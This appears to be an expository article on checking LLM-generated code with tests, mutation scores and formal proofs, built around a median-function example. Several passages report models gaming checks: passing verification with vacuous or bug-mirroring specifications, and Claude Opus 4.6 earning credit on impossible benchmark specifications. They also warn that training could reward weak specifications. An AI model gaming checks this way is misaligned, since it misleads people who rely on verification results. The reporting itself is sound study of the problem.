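Language models can write the rules, but some of their rules are useless because they hold in correct and faulty programs alike. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least zero. Other rules find real faults. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied two systems that write tests based on such rules, using ten programs, including compilers and databases. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated others' reports. Maintainers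 confirmed 65 of the remaining 136.

### Testing the tests

In mutation testing, a tool makes many slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test (*Test vs Mutant*, 2026). Suppose a tool makes three mutants of a correct median program. One doesn't sort the list, one returns the element one place past the middle, and one returns the lower of two middle numbers instead of averaging them. Tests on [1,2,3] and [5] catch only the second mutant, for a score of one in three. Adding a test on [3,1,2] catches the missing sort, and one on [1,2] catches the missing average.

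A more common measure is coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. Sion and April cite research that found coverage only weakly related to how many faults tests catch, after accounting for the number of tests, whereas catching mutants correlates with catching real faults. Tests of the median program on [1,2,3] and [1,2], for example, can reach full line coverage without detecting a missing sort.

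The mutation score still depends on the test writer. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared ten model configurations and four prompt styles on 100 Python classes. The choice of model affected the mutation score about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt.

A more basic limit is that mutation testing treats the original program as correct. Suppose a median function doesn't sort its input, and its test wrongly requires 1 for [3,1,2]. A mutant that returns the next element gives 2, the true median, but the test rejects it, which raises the mutation score. Mutation testing is also poor at revealing missing code. If the programmer forgot about empty lists, there is no empty-list code to alter.

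One remedy is to look for mutants that the existing tests miss. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses a language model to write mutants that pass a benchmark's basic tests but fail the larger EvalPlus set. This exposes gaps in the basic tests only where the larger set is stronger and correct.

### A valid proof about a wrong program

In formal verification, somebody writes the specification in logical notation. A precondition defines which inputs are valid, and a postcondition defines how the output must relate to the input. In languages such as Dafny, and in Verus, which verifies Rust code, an automatic solver does most of the proving using hints. A typical hint is a loop invariant, a fact that stays true each time the program goes round a loop. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof and a small program called the kernel checks it.

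For the median, the precondition could be that the list isn't empty, and the postcondition could be the rule about halves. A proof would then guarantee the right answer for every list of odd length, including [41,7,12].

Now suppose the postcondition is only that the answer is an element of the list. The program that doesn't sort returns the element at position n/2, rounded down, where n is the length of the list and positions count from 0. If n is at least 1, this position lies between 0 and n − 1, so the program returns an element of the list. This proves that the program meets the postcondition for every non-empty list, but it still returns 1 for [3,1,2].

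A program can even pass verification with no postcondition. The verifier then checks little more than that the program finishes and never reads outside a list's bounds. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an earlier method for writing Dafny programs, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of its attempts at HumanEval problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the method's prompt had none, so the model was probably copying its form. Since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's tests, most of the programs were good, but passing verification was hardly any evidence of that.

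Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on a Rust version of MBPP, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed them on a set of contest problems. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, but the researchers caution that faulty tests or errors in translating the programs to Rust could explain some of the failures.

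### Models can now write the proofs

Several benchmarks score the code, the specification and the proof separately. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 tasks written in Lean. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) has 1,006 contest problems adapted to Rust and Verus. The table shows how often the best models succeeded with one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three |
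|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |

Both papers call proof the main bottleneck. That was no longer true by October 2026. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the code and specifications for the 1,007 problems then in the collection into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all at a median cost of $1.20 each. The model could submit each proof up to 40 times and never needed more than seven. The researchers work for a company that sells verification, but Lean's kernel checked every proof, and no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for the model to have memorized. On the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts, the model proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

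In this experiment the specifications came with the problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) also supplies them, and models must write the code and a proof. On 157 tasks adapted from VERINA, at least one of nine models succeeded on 87.3% in Dafny and 46.8% in Verus. Adding a description in ordinary language didn't raise either figure. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will apply to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

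### Half of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets 161 tasks in which a model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The model must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. The best systems in the original evaluation completed one task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark with three newer agents and found faults in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's makers reviewed and accepted every finding.

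Fifteen of the references used "and" where they needed "if ... then". In the median example, this would turn "if the list isn't empty, the answer is its median" into "the list isn't empty and the answer is its median", which no program can satisfy for an empty list. CLEVER's rule counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both, so two impossible specifications are equivalent because no program meets either. Claude Opus 4.6 earned credit this way on two of the faulty tasks.

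Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct for 34 of the faulty tasks. The proofs don't establish that these programs do what the description asks, though some may, since a specification that is too weak also allows correct programs.

The faults also made the agents look less capable than they were. By CLEVER's standard, Claude completed at most 59 tasks. It completed 151 of the 157 feasible tasks when Sosso and colleagues let it prove programs against its own specifications and counted every specification that the agent judged a defensible reading of the description. For 13 tasks with sound references, the description allowed a second reading, and CLEVER rejected specifications that followed it. A test that requires 1.5 for [1,2] causes the same kind of false rejection.

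### Tests for specifications

Benchmark makers often still use tests to check whether a specification is right. VERINA's evaluator first tries to prove that a model's specification matches the reference. If that fails, it runs both on stored examples, then uses property-based testing for the cases that remain. Xie and colleagues turned their postconditions into programs that could accept or reject an output, and ran them on deliberately wrong outputs. This exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak. One, for finding the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

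*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) graded specifications for 581 Codeforces problems using the site's tests and its contestants' hacks. To pass, a specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and the wrong outputs that real programs had produced when hacked. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems and GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only that specifications accept what they should.

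That model often understood the problems whose specifications it got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had its code for 187 of them, and it had solved 153 in Python. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests showed to be wrong. So the number of faults found still depends on the contest setters and the rivals who wrote hacks, though their tests now check specifications instead of programs.

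### Specifications that follow the bug

A model that writes both the specification and the program can omit the same requirement from both. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested four models on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. On average, 71% of the programs verified against the model's own specification, but only about 44% also had a specification that covered every requirement on a list prepared by people. So nearly four in ten verified programs had an incomplete specification.

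Using the verifier's feedback to repair programs did little to fix incomplete specifications. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but those that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Fuller specifications can also be harder to satisfy. When Kimi K2.7 Code wrote more complete ones for Rust, its verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Training a model to produce verified programs could therefore reward it for writing weak specifications, unless someone checks the specifications separately.

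Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a contest problem and a C program that might be wrong, and asked for a specification to check the program against. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 126 of 500 correct programs and 33 of 903 wrong ones passed verification. In 27 of those 33 cases, the specification repeated the program's mistake. In the median example, this would mean reading the program that doesn't sort and writing the postcondition "the answer is the element in the middle position".

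Verification was still good evidence here, since correct programs passed it about seven times as often as wrong ones. If half the programs were wrong, about one in eight verified programs would be wrong. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current models in normal use may do better.

### What a proof settles

If people have agreed on a specification and it is correct, a proof removes several of the problems with tests. It covers inputs that nobody thought of, and it holds whether a person or a model wrote the program. The number of attempts doesn't matter either, because a sound checker never accepts a false proof. Claude Opus 5.5's repeated submissions to Lean therefore don't weaken its results.

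A proof's guarantee applies to the formal statement, and people still have to connect that statement to the software and to what they want. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate each Verus specification for their own system. They checked 658 of the restatements with the benchmark's tests and relied on reviews, mostly of samples, for the rest. They also ran some of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases to compare them with the originals. A proof about Jackson and Zave's turnstile program wouldn't prevent two people from squeezing through on one push.

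One hope is that people will read the specification instead of the code. This does not save much reading on contest problems, where the median specification in VeriContest is 26 lines long and the median program is 33. But the specification leaves out how the program works, so it may be easier to compare with the original request.

A formal specification also makes some gaps easier to find. For example, one can try to prove that it allows only one answer for each input. With the rule about halves, the proof fails on [1,2], where 1 and 2 both qualify, so the problem with even-length lists shows up before anybody has written a program. A prover can't determine how to handle them, because that depends on what the user wants the median for.
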